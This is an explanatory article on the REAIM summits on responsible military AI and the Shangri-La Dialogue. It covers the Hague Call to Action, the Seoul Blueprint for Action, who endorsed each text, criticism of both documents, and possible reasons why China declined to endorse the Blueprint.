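# The Shangri-La Dialogue and the REAIM summits on responsible military AI

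## The Shangri-La Dialogue and the first REAIM summit, The Hague 2023

REAIM, short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, is a series of summits at which governments discuss how armed forces should use artificial intelligence (AI). The Netherlands and South Korea held the first in The Hague in February 2023. Later summits took place in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Each summit has ended with a short political document that governments may endorse without taking on any legal duty.

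The Shangri-La Dialogue is an Asian defence summit, separate from REAIM, that meets every year in Singapore and is named after the hotel that hosts it. Dutch and Singaporean ministers have spoken there in favour of the REAIM process. They had good reason to, because the Dialogue draws many of the governments whose support REAIM needs, including China and the United States, but its format limits what a minister can achieve there.

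### How the Dialogue works

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, has run the Dialogue since 2002, with backing from the Singapore government and money from arms and technology companies. IISS (2024) counted 581 delegates at the 2024 meeting. More than half were senior officials and officers from 50 national delegations and three intergovernmental organisations, including 32 ministers and 25 chiefs of defence. Analysts and business people also attend, and more than 300 journalists came that year. Attendance varies, and Singapore's Ministry of Defence expected 44 countries at the 2026 meeting (*Singapore To Host 23rd Shangri-La Dialogue*, 2026).

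Ministers give speeches in the plenary sessions (seven in 2024) and then take questions from the floor. The American defence secretary usually speaks first on Saturday and the Chinese minister first on Sunday, each alone, while other ministers appear in threes. The special sessions (six in 2024) are smaller public panels on single subjects, and one that year dealt with AI, cyber defence and future warfare. Speaking roles at the Dialogue go mostly to government officials. Senior defence officials from the participating countries meet in Singapore each January to help shape the agenda.

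The rest of the Dialogue happens in private. IISS arranged 91 bilateral meetings in 2024 and understood that many more took place without its help. These meetings may matter more than the speeches, but there is no public record of them unless one side publishes something. Researchers who want to know what ministers told each other about military AI usually have to rely on the plenary and special sessions.

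The Shangri-La Dialogue produces no agreed text. *The Shangri-La dialogues* (2023), a commentary in The Strategist from an Australian defence institute, notes that the meeting "demands no consensus or final communique". Delegates have no draft to amend or vote on. A minister can therefore use the Dialogue to win support for a process such as REAIM, but governments needed a separate summit to adopt a document.

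### Why the Netherlands and South Korea began REAIM

The idea for the REAIM summit goes back to a Dutch parliamentary motion of April 2019. In October 2021 the cabinet told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it planned an international conference on new technologies and arms control, with AI as the main subject.

Governments were already discussing AI and weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon. Those talks covered only autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, and they ran by consensus, so a single state could block a decision. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, the fullest independent account of the Hague meeting, records that the Geneva talks produced 11 non-binding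 principles in 2019 and made little progress towards a ban after that.

Armed forces were also adopting AI for many purposes besides autonomous weapons. In a January 2023 letter to parliament, filed under the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), the Dutch foreign and defence ministers said they expected AI to be decisive for data analysis, decision support, and intelligence and reconnaissance. The defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, added logistics in a statement that the Government of the Netherlands issued after the summit. Talks on autonomous weapons do not cover programs that rank intelligence reports or propose plans of attack, because these programs do not fire weapons themselves, but they may influence the decision to fire.

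In an earlier letter, dated July 2022 and included in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2022), the Dutch ministers ruled out decisions on autonomous weapons outside the Geneva convention, which they did not want to replace. By then they had opened talks with 17 countries about what the conference might produce. According to the letter, the conference was meant both to address the risks of military AI and to make the case that armed forces need it. REAIM was therefore never simply an arms-control project, and much of the later quarrel over it is about whether to accept that starting point.

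South Korea co-hosted the summit at the Dutch government's request. The summit also carried out an agreement made by President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Mark Rutte in November 2022, according to Kang (2023), in *Foreign minister stresses need for responsible use of AI in military domain*. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Park Jin* (Park, 2023), the Korean foreign minister gave two reasons for co-hosting: the threat from North Korea and his country's standing as a leading Asian developer of AI. He also said that countries that come late to AI will have "natural reservations" about any control that might stop them from developing their own, a difficulty the organisers would meet again.

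### The summit of 15–16 February 2023

Some 2,000 people from more than 100 countries, including 80 national delegations, attended the summit in The Hague. Registration was open to experts and other interested people. The programme announced in the Government of the Netherlands' *Registration now open for REAIM Summit 2023* (2022) included governments, the UN, NATO and the European Commission; companies such as Airbus, Thales and IBM; universities and research institutes; and campaigning groups such as PAX, a Dutch peace organisation. The organisers wanted companies to attend because civilian firms develop most AI.

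Outside organisations led most of the summit's public sessions, more than 45 of them, on subjects ranging from drone swarms and biased data to AI in the command of nuclear weapons. On the second day, ministers and officials from 80 states met in private, and at the end the Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, announced the joint document.

The organisers did not invite Russia to the summit because it had invaded Ukraine the year before, according to the Reuters report *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (Sterling, 2023). Ukraine did not attend either.

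At the summit, South Korea also offered to host a second one, and Hoekstra announced a Global Commission of experts to advise on how states should govern military AI.

### The Call to Action

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) has 25 numbered points. Its short preamble says that AI brings great opportunities for armed forces and also risks, "many of which we cannot foresee to date". It says states should use AI in accordance with their international legal obligations and without undermining security, stability or accountability.

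Points 1 to 16 are mostly statements of what the endorsers recognise. They start with AI's possible effects on international security (point 1) and its potential uses, including to reduce harm to civilians (2). The endorsers then admit that they cannot fully foresee the consequences (3), see a need to learn more (4) and acknowledge existing strategies and principles (5). Point 6 comes closest to a promise about conduct, saying that the endorsers "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". Point 7 is about assessing risks by type of application and military context.

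Point 8 is probably the most candid. A force that adopts AI too late may be at a military disadvantage, and one that adopts it too early, without enough research and testing, may cause accidental harm. The text contains no guidance on how a government should choose between these risks.

The next points concern practice. States should work with companies, academics and civil society (9), handle data lawfully and check its quality from the design phase onwards (10), and pay attention to every stage from development to use (11). Point 12 affirms safeguards and human oversight, but adds "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This could be read as a warning that tired or hurried operators make poor safeguards, or as an excuse for thinner oversight when events move fast. Soldiers who use AI should understand its limits, including biased data (13). The last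 three points in this part favour exchanging good practice (14), helping developing countries in particular to benefit from AI and deal with its risks (15), and continuing the discussion (16).

Points 17 to 25 contain the requests, and those made of states are modest. The endorsers commit to continuing the dialogue (17). They invite states to build knowledge through research and training (18) and to write national strategies and principles for responsible military AI (19). They welcome other initiatives (20), support more research, especially on how humans and machines work together (21), and ask academics and think tanks for practical solutions (22). They ask companies to share good practice as far as national security and trade secrets allow (23). They also encourage further dialogue on best practices (24) and invite everyone to join (25).

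The Call to Action does not define AI or "responsible". It does not mention autonomous weapons, drones or nuclear weapons, although the public sessions dealt with all of them. It bans no use of AI, sets no deadline and creates no body to check whether anyone has followed it. It also does not mention the United Nations or the Geneva talks. The Dutch ministers had told parliament three weeks earlier that they wanted safeguards for international humanitarian law, the body of rules that governs conduct in war, but the text does not name that law and covers it only with the general phrase "international law".

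### Who endorsed it

In his closing speech, Hoekstra spoke of "more than 60 countries" (Hoekstra (2023)), and press reports that day gave 60 or more. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) published an official list with 57 entries, including Palestine. In later letters to parliament, the Dutch ministers wrote of "almost 60" and then "more than 50". Hoekstra gave no names, so it is unclear which governments he counted beyond the 57. The list is the better source because each name can be checked.

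The United States, China, Britain and France are on the list of endorsers, which leaves Russia as the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that did not endorse. Some reference pages wrongly include Russia, which the organisers had not invited.

China unexpectedly endorsed the Call to Action, although its representative, Jian Tan, had told the summit that countries should work through the United Nations. Dutch ministers emphasized China's support. About 20 of the states that attended did not endorse the call, including India, Brazil, South Africa and Israel. Brazil and South Africa want a ban on autonomous weapons and may have feared that a softer document would draw attention away from that goal. This cannot fully explain their decision, since Chile had joined Brazil in proposing binding rules in Geneva and still endorsed the call.

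### The criticism, and the organisers' answer

Critics immediately attacked the document for having no legal force. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told Sterling that it left states free to develop military AI "in any way they see fit" provided they could call the result responsible. "Where is the enforcement mechanism?" she asked. Gizmodo reported that rights groups dismissed the outcome as "feeble". Critics also pointed out that it did not address weapons that could kill with no human intervention.

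Speakers at the summit agreed that AI should be used responsibly but disagreed about what that meant. *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* (2023), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that this vagueness can do harm, because a government that has endorsed "responsible AI" can point to its endorsement when others ask it to negotiate binding rules.

Hammelburg, a member of parliament for the liberal party D66, asked the ministers who organised the summit why they had not sought a political commitment to ban fully autonomous weapons. They replied, in Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2023), *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken*, that they had deliberately kept the summit broad. They wanted to raise military AI on the political agenda and improve understanding of it, and so help bring about stronger regulation in time. They preferred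 to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, because all the major military powers belong to it and few states were willing to negotiate elsewhere. They doubted that a treaty without those powers would work. In June 2023 they told parliament, in a further letter in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), that international agreements on military AI remained the final goal.

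This is a fair answer to the complaint about autonomous weapons but a much weaker one to the complaint about vagueness. The organisers could have left those weapons to the Geneva talks and still written something definite about testing, legal review or the training of operators. It is unclear whether China and the United States would both have endorsed such a text, and the Dutch ministers plainly valued having both countries as endorsers.

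On the same day, Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins presented a more definite text at the summit, the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It is also non-binding, but it contains 12 guidelines for how armed forces should behave. These include carrying out legal reviews and putting senior officials in charge of overseeing high-consequence uses such as weapons. Just Security called it the more specific and ambitious of the two documents and noted that neither refers to the other. The declaration began as one government's proposal, whereas the Dutch had prepared the Call to Action in consultation with countries from every region. Human Rights Watch criticised the declaration, challenging Washington to define the "appropriate" levels of human judgement it asks for and to start negotiating binding law.

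The Call to Action had the wider reach, but it had little support in Southeast Asia, where the Dialogue meets. Only Singapore and Malaysia had endorsed it among the ten countries then in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The Dutch ministers told parliament they would keep working with governments that had not yet joined.

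## From The Hague to Seoul, 2023–2024: the Dialogue, regional meetings and the Blueprint for Action

At the Dialogue of 2–4 June 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea had an early chance to approach the governments that had not endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague. Both countries' defence ministers spoke there, as did Ng Eng Hen, the defence minister of Singapore, which had endorsed the Call to Action. As far as the published texts and reports show, none of the three mentioned REAIM at that Dialogue or the next, in June 2024. REAIM advanced instead through smaller meetings of officials and then through the second summit, in Seoul.

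### The Dialogue of June 2023

The evidence is firmest for Ng, because his ministry published his whole speech. In *Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen*, Ng (2023) talked about rising military budgets and how rarely American and Chinese officers now met, and urged both sides to build channels of communication before a crisis. He did not mention REAIM or AI.

The evidence for the other two ministers is an agenda and a news report. Mesazona's blog post *20th Asia Security Summit 2023 in Singapore June 2* (2023) reproduces the IISS agenda, which lists the Dutch minister, Kajsa Ollongren, in a special session on managing European and Asian security together. Ukraine's defence minister and Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, are listed in the same session. The South Korean minister, Lee Jong-sup, spoke in a plenary session on regional tensions. He called for "resolute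 and unified" international cooperation against North Korea's weapons programmes, according to The Korea Daily's *U.S.-China tensions overshadow Shangri-La Dialogue*. Neither source mentions REAIM, though either minister may have made a passing remark that went unreported.

The programme for the 2023 Dialogue included an opening-day session on cyber and technological competition. The Diplomat's *At SLD 2023, ASEAN Defense Officials Must Tackle Tech Issues* (2023) encouraged Southeast Asian defence agencies to make use of it. The speakers on the agenda came from the United States, Japan, Singapore and Lithuania, so neither of the governments behind REAIM was on the panel.

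### The regional consultations of early 2024

Singapore did its main work for REAIM outside the Dialogue. On 26 and 27 February 2024 its Ministry of Defence, together with the Netherlands and South Korea, hosted the first REAIM regional consultations, which were for Asia. The S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore organised the event with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Geneva. RSIS's *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024) reports that defence and foreign affairs officials from 15 countries, including Singapore, exchanged views and practices and discussed where they might cooperate. In the keynote address, Brigadier-General Frederick Choo of Singapore's defence ministry called for "an all-hands approach between nations, and within nations".

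According to *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (Ng, 2024), China, India and members of ASEAN sent representatives. The meeting therefore included governments that had not joined the Call to Action, such as India, six months before the Seoul summit. Officials spent two days discussing only military AI, which the Dialogue's format does not allow.

Further consultations followed in Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago in the first half of 2024, along with an online meeting for Europe and North America. Manoj Harjani, a research fellow at RSIS, thought their inclusiveness was probably their most important feature. In RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), he writes that the meetings let smaller and poorer countries make themselves heard and reflect on their own positions, and that the workshops stressed the need to build national expertise and coordinate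 within regions before seeking a global consensus. Harjani coordinates the RSIS programme that co-organised the Singapore meeting, so he is not a neutral judge.

### The Dialogue of June 2024

The next Dialogue, from 31 May to 2 June 2024, included a special session on AI, cyber defence and future warfare. Ollongren was not on that panel but spoke in a session on deterrence with the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, a French admiral and, again, Cui. According to the IISS report on the meeting, she said that the Netherlands sought partnerships, including in the Global South, and cooperation on new technologies such as space, cyber and AI. Neither that report nor BENS's *Highlights from the 2024 Shangri-La Dialogue* (2024), a summary prepared for an American business group concerned with national security, records her coming any closer to the subject of REAIM.

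Ollongren also met the Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, on the sidelines. The Philippines' Presidential Communications Office quoted Teodoro on working with the Dutch against cybercrime and espionage. The Philippines endorsed the Blueprint for Action later that year, but there is no evidence linking the endorsement to this conversation.

South Korea's new defence minister, Shin Won-sik, spoke in a plenary session just over three months before his country was due to host the second summit. According to the IISS summary, he spoke about North Korea's missiles and its arms sales to Russia. Like Ollongren, he may have said something about REAIM that the editors left out.

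The full text of *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (Ng, 2024) again contains no reference to REAIM or AI, although Ng's ministry had hosted the Asian consultations three months earlier. He told delegates that his main message, as in previous years, was that Asia must avoid a war. He spent the speech on Taiwan, the South China Sea and contacts between the American and Chinese armed forces. He may have judged these matters more urgent, since he had only one short speech a year in front of both governments.

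### What the speakers on AI asked for

General Timothy Haugh, head of United States Cyber Command, spoke first in the AI session and promoted the American Political Declaration, which 55 states had endorsed by then. He presented the United States as committed to responsible and secure AI, in contrast to countries that use the technology to control their societies. He asked governments to consider the values behind new technologies before adopting them.

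Lieutenant General Ahsan Gulrez of Pakistan's Joint Staff Headquarters was more worried about who would get the technology. He said that small states, armed groups and technology companies were gaining access to it, and that armed forces were having to change their doctrine in response. He asked for international rules to regulate military AI, make its use more transparent and keep the technology accessible.

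Admiral Rob Bauer, who chaired NATO's Military Committee, reminded the audience that soldiers in Ukraine were still fighting from trenches with artillery. He wanted more cooperation on new technologies and more partnership with private companies, but he was uneasy about the weakening of arms control. According to NATO (2024), he warned that as technology increases the power to destroy, "our ability to regulate is rapidly decreasing". He hoped that states would hold on to the existing international order. The published accounts don't mention him proposing a new agreement.

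Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, made the most specific request. In *Speech given by Mirjana Spoljaric* (2024), she asked states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 that would ban those that behave unpredictably and those that target people, and strictly limit the rest. She also asked states to agree on how to protect their societies from digital attack. Her remarks on AI that helps commanders decide whom to target were closest to REAIM's subject. She argued that such systems can speed up decisions beyond what people can follow, and that human judgement must stay central wherever lives are at stake.

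Spoljaric's full text does not mention REAIM, and neither do the IISS and NATO accounts of the session. Delegates would have heard about other government efforts on military AI, namely an American declaration and a proposed treaty.

### The summit in Seoul

South Korea held the second REAIM summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. It drew 1,952 participants, including 38 of ministerial rank, according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). As in The Hague, most of the programme was open to companies, academics and campaigners as well as officials. The South Korean foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) describes three main panels, 47 smaller sessions and an exhibition in the hotel lobby, where Korean companies showed how armed forces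 might use their AI products. On the second day the foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, chaired a roundtable of government representatives, and the summit closed with the announcement of the Blueprint for Action.

At a lunch for ministers in Seoul, Ng made the case for REAIM, which he had not done at the Dialogue. He compared military AI with social media, which governments had tried to regulate only after companies had built their businesses on weak safeguards. He wanted early rules for military AI because failures in AI-enabled weapons, conventional or nuclear, could be "catastrophic, devastating and even existential". He said the main obstacle was that every country will want to use AI to gain an edge over its adversaries.

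### What the Blueprint for Action contains

The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) has a preamble and 20 points in three parts, on international security, responsible use and future governance. Its endorsers "invite all stakeholders", from states to companies and universities, to affirm, recognise, stress or commit to these points. This wording is weaker than the title suggests, because the endorsers do not directly promise to carry them out.

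The Blueprint is more specific about international law than the Call to Action, which has only the general phrase. Point 7 says that states must develop and use military AI in accordance with international law and lists the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law, each "as applicable". Point 11 encourages legal reviews, in which a government checks, before adopting a new weapon, whether the law would allow its use. Harjani considers this one of the most promising parts of the text but points out that few countries have the lawyers and engineers to carry out such reviews. AI is also harder to review than a missile because the same software can serve many purposes.

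The Blueprint is also firmer on human control. In The Hague, the endorsers had said they would work to ensure that people remain responsible. Point 9 of the Blueprint states that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines". It also calls for "appropriate human involvement" in the development and use of military AI, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. The Blueprint does not define "appropriate", a word that Human Rights Watch had challenged in the American declaration. It omits the Call to Action's reminder that human oversight has limits, and says instead that the personnel concerned should be able to understand, explain and trace what an AI system produces.

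The Blueprint lists risks from military AI but gives no method for assessing them. Ruben Brekelmans, who had succeeded Ollongren as Dutch defence minister, made it sound more thorough when he told the Reuters reporter Joyce Lee (*South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*) that it set out what kind of risk assessments should be made. The preamble says that risks need to be "identified, assessed and addressed". Point 3 lists where they may come from, including design flaws, biased data and deliberate misuse, and warns of arms races, miscalculation and escalation. Point 4 picks out five uses for special attention: weapons, decision support in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. A defence ministry could use these points as a checklist of things to worry about. The Call to Action at least linked risk assessment to the type of application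 and the military context.

Point 10 includes testing in a long list of measures, along with national oversight, continuous monitoring, training and "clear accountability frameworks". The commitment is only to further discussions on developing these measures, so a government could keep it without testing anything.

The Blueprint addresses weapons of mass destruction, which the Call to Action did not mention. Point 5 stresses the need to prevent AI from contributing to their spread to states or to groups such as terrorists, and adds that AI should support disarmament and arms control. Point 6 calls for strong controls to stop "irresponsible actors", a term the Blueprint does not define, from acquiring and misusing harmful military AI. It says these controls should not undermine fair access to AI for civilian purposes.

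The sentence on nuclear weapons, also in point 5, drew the most attention. It calls it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement for all actions" that are "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) summarised this as a rule that people should make the key decisions, but the wording covers more than the decisions. "Informing" plausibly includes the warnings and intelligence that reach a leader beforehand, and "executing" the steps that carry out an order afterwards. The sentence does not exclude AI from any of these stages, since a system can assist an operator who remains in control. The word "sovereign" leaves the decision to each nuclear-armed state. A final clause adds "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which presumably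 made the sentence easier to accept for governments that reject nuclear weapons.

The last part of the Blueprint is mostly about continuing the conversation. It calls for help for developing countries and for more discussion of how armed forces collect, store, share and delete data. Point 19 also acknowledges other processes that the Call to Action had left out, including the American declaration, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and discussions at the UN. The Blueprint replaces the Call's warning about the danger of adopting AI too early with an assurance, in point 12, that work on responsible use need not hamper research and innovation.

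The Blueprint is therefore much more specific about its subjects than about what governments should do. Joyce Lee reported that South Korean officials themselves thought earlier texts, such as the American declaration, had already covered many of the same issues. They thought the summit's advantage was that it kept many countries and organisations talking without any one dominating.

### Sixty-one endorsements

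South Korea's foreign ministry counted 61 states supporting the Blueprint at the close of the summit, and Cho (2024), in *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, spoke of "more than 60 countries". This was only slightly more than the 57 entries on the official list for the Call to Action, and some earlier endorsers, including China, did not support the Blueprint. Months of consultation had done little to widen support in Southeast Asia. Harjani wrote that by January 2025 only three ASEAN members, Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines, had endorsed the Blueprint. Malaysia had endorsed the Call to Action but not the Blueprint.

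The number of countries that did not endorse is less certain. The usual attendance figure is 96 countries, which would leave 35, but *International Guidelines for Military AI*, a news item that drew on Reuters, reported that "China and roughly 30 other countries did not sign".

The most likely explanation is that the two figures start from different totals. *Minister for Defence Attends 2nd REAIM Summit* (Singapore Ministry of Defence, 2024) gives 96 as the number of countries that all participants came from, including academics, business people and campaigners. South Korea's foreign ministry said that "over 90" states had government representatives at the roundtable. Subtracting 61 from a little over 90 gives about 30. No source sets out this calculation, and Joyce Lee's report that all 96 countries sent government representatives complicates it. A reporter could also have rounded 35 down.

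Both subtractions also assume that every state that endorsed the Blueprint attended the summit. It is safest to say that 61 states had endorsed it when the summit closed and that roughly 30 to 35 of those present had not.

### Harjani's call for resources

Harjani welcomed the Blueprint as a step forward but argued that it would achieve little unless governments committed resources to it. He found no guidance in the text on how to carry out its recommendations, and no institution through which countries could pay for the work. The text supports his criticism, since points 15 and 16 promise cooperation to help countries build their expertise but contain no fund, budget or timetable.

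Harjani suggested that each of the five co-hosts could lead a working group on one subject. Governments that had endorsed the Blueprint could finance a larger role for the Global Commission announced in The Hague, and the organisers could make the regional consultations permanent. He thought many governments would rather pay for regional work, over which they have more influence, than for a global body. But he expected difficulties in Southeast Asia, because ASEAN members prefer not to interfere in one another's affairs and may not welcome a common approach to legal reviews.

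Working groups would be fairly cheap, and they could start with governments that already agree. It is less clear why countries that accepted the Blueprint because it required nothing of them would agree to finance it. Harjani's regional proposal partly answers this, but he does not say how much money the work would need or which governments might provide it.

None of the co-hosts appears to have answered him directly. Cho had already told the Seoul summit that the next task was to turn principles into "concrete actions", though he named no budget. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later reported another regional consultation, where governments shared updates on their policies since Seoul. The outcome text of the 2026 summit, published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says it is time for steps towards "operationalization" of the principles.

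## Why China attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse its document

Chinese officials gave no public reason at the time for declining to endorse the Blueprint for Action. Existing explanations are inferred from what China had said about military AI before the Seoul summit and what it did afterwards, and some fit the evidence much better than others.

### What Chinese officials said in The Hague and Seoul

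Tan Jian, the Chinese ambassador to the Netherlands, led China's delegation in The Hague in February 2023. According to Shine's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance*, he wanted the UN to be "the main channel" for governing AI and developing countries to have a larger voice. He opposed the pursuit of absolute military advantage through AI. He also opposed "man-made barriers" in science and technology, probably meaning foreign export controls. China then endorsed the Call to Action, although it does not mention the UN.

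Ma Shengkun, a deputy director general in the foreign ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation in Seoul. China took part in the ministerial roundtable on the second day, according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use*, but did not endorse the Blueprint that followed. Ma's remarks appeared in the state-run newspaper Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), which took them from the Xinhua news agency. He asked the major powers in particular to respect other countries' security concerns and to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. He also encouraged governments to assess risks and train their personnel. The Blueprint covers most of this too, so his published remarks contain little sign of an objection.

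Chinese academics also attended. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says South Korea's foreign ministry invited it to bring Chinese experts. The centre says it also ran its own session on military AI, with speakers from the UN's disarmament research institute, the American AI company Anthropic and several universities (CISS, 2024).

The day after the summit, the Chinese broadcaster Dragon TV asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning for details of China's participation (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). Mao said that China had sent a delegation "upon invitation" and pointed to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023. She listed the principles the delegation had presented, including a "people-centered approach" and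 multilateralism, and said that the other parties had received them well, but she did not mention the Blueprint.

*Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024) also noted that Mao did not explain China's decision. The Global Times complained that Reuters and other foreign media had "hyped" the decision, but it did not dispute that China had not endorsed the document.

### China's own position on military AI

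China set out its position most fully in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which it submitted to the Geneva talks on conventional weapons. The ministry asked countries, "especially major countries", to develop and use military AI prudently and responsibly, not to seek absolute military advantage, and never to use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony.

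Much of the 2021 paper resembles the Blueprint. In both texts, people remain responsible for what AI systems do, weapons must comply with international humanitarian law, and developing countries should get help. China's wording on human control is stricter. The ministry wrote that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time, whereas the Blueprint has only "appropriate human involvement". But the ministry did not define "relevant", so a government could use that word to exempt almost any system.

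The texts differ more on how quickly armed forces should adopt AI and on who may have access to it. In 2021 the ministry wanted countries to avoid the premature use of technologies that could have serious consequences. The Call to Action contains a similar warning, which the Blueprint omits. The ministry also opposed "overstretching the notion of national security" and asked countries to remove barriers to technology, but point 6 of the Blueprint calls for strong controls to keep harmful military AI from "irresponsible actors". Chinese diplomats could easily have read this as support for export controls like those they were complaining about, even though the point also protects fair access to civilian AI. However, Mao said nothing about point 6, and China's own paper favours measures against the proliferation of military AI.

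The text that Mao cited, the Chinese foreign ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), contains much less on the subject. It is mainly about civilian AI, with one sentence on military use, in which China again asks major countries for a "prudent and responsible attitude". According to *China's Defense Ministry calls for 'prudent and responsible' approach to AI* (Jiang, 2023), defence ministry spokesman Wu Qian repeated that phrase a month later and praised the Initiative. The Initiative is more definite about how countries should make rules. China wanted wide participation and decisions by consensus, supported talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of the technology.

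At the Dialogue on 2 June 2024, three months before the Seoul summit, China's defence minister, Dong Jun, offered to work with other countries to "strengthen security governance in emerging areas", according to the official summary from China's State Council. BENS lists this as the last of six proposals for improving security in the region. The phrase could include military AI, but the idea that Dong had it in mind is only an inference. Xinhua's *China promotes open, equal security cooperation to anchor stability, development* (2024) reports at length on his call for "true multilateralism" in regional security and does not mention AI. His proposal is in any case too general to conflict with anything in the Blueprint.

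### The sentence on nuclear weapons

Harjani (RSIS, 2025) identified three potentially important points in the Blueprint: human control over the use of nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data governance. China had already called for new weapons to comply with international law and for limits on the military use of AI data. But neither the 2021 paper nor the Initiative mentions nuclear weapons, so the Blueprint's sentence on them looks like a possible obstacle, and some of the press treated it as the main one.

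The headline of an AFP story in Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), is misleading. China declined to endorse the Blueprint, a 20-point document on military AI that contains no such ban. Part of one point covers nuclear weapons, and it calls for human control and involvement. The whole document is also non-binding, as the AFP story makes clear.

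*China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), by the American media company GZERO, has better evidence for the nuclear explanation. It reports that the White House had earlier disclosed China's refusal to commit to keeping nuclear decisions in human hands. Tarun Chhabra, a technology official at the US National Security Council, had said that summer that every country should make this commitment. Experts told GZERO that China had signalled support at the UN for human control of powerful weapons but avoided direct official statements. China was therefore reluctant to make the commitment shortly before the Seoul summit, but GZERO did not show that this was why China stayed out of the Blueprint.

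China made the promise two months later, when Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records both leaders' agreement that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The official Chinese summary of the meeting made the same point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.

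China's agreement to the Lima statement makes it hard to argue that China rejects the principle. It may still have disliked the Blueprint's broader wording, which covers the steps before and after a decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. China may also have preferred to give this assurance directly to the United States, from which it could expect something in return. In Lima, it could settle the wording with one other government. The readout says both leaders supported developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", which matches the phrase in China's 2021 paper word for word. In November 2026, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to the US treasury secretary (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent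 says*).

The list of endorsers also gives little support to the nuclear explanation. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan all have nuclear weapons and endorsed the Blueprint. Most of the 30 or so governments that did not endorse it have no nuclear weapons, so they had no arsenal for the sentence in point 5 to restrict.

### The United Nations and the choice of forum

Woojoo Hong, a researcher on Asia, suggests that China prefers UN-led frameworks to agreements it sees as dominated by the West. In the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024), Hong points out that in July China had introduced its own General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI expertise, and that it promoted Xi's Initiative at the ministerial roundtable in Seoul.

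China's next vote at the UN supports this reading. On 24 December 2024 China voted for General Assembly resolution 79/239, on military AI and its implications for international peace and security. The Netherlands and South Korea had tabled the resolution, and South Korean officials had said in September that they planned to base UN discussions on the Blueprint. It passed with 159 votes in favour, 2 against and 5 abstentions, according to the voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024). Russia and North Korea voted against, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The resolution was the Assembly's first on the subject, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*.

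China was therefore willing to support a text by REAIM's two founders once they brought it to the UN. The vote also makes it less likely that China declined to endorse the Blueprint because of the international law it cites. The UN resolution's preamble affirms that the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law apply to military AI, and the Blueprint lists the same three.

But the resolution demanded little of states. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reports that the draft, approved earlier in committee by 165 votes to 2 with 6 abstentions, encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and to help developing countries voluntarily. The draft also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, mainly on matters other than autonomous weapons, and to write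 a report. It did not call for human control over nuclear weapons or list any tests or safeguards. China may have voted for the resolution because it came from the UN or because it was undemanding, but we can't tell which from the vote.

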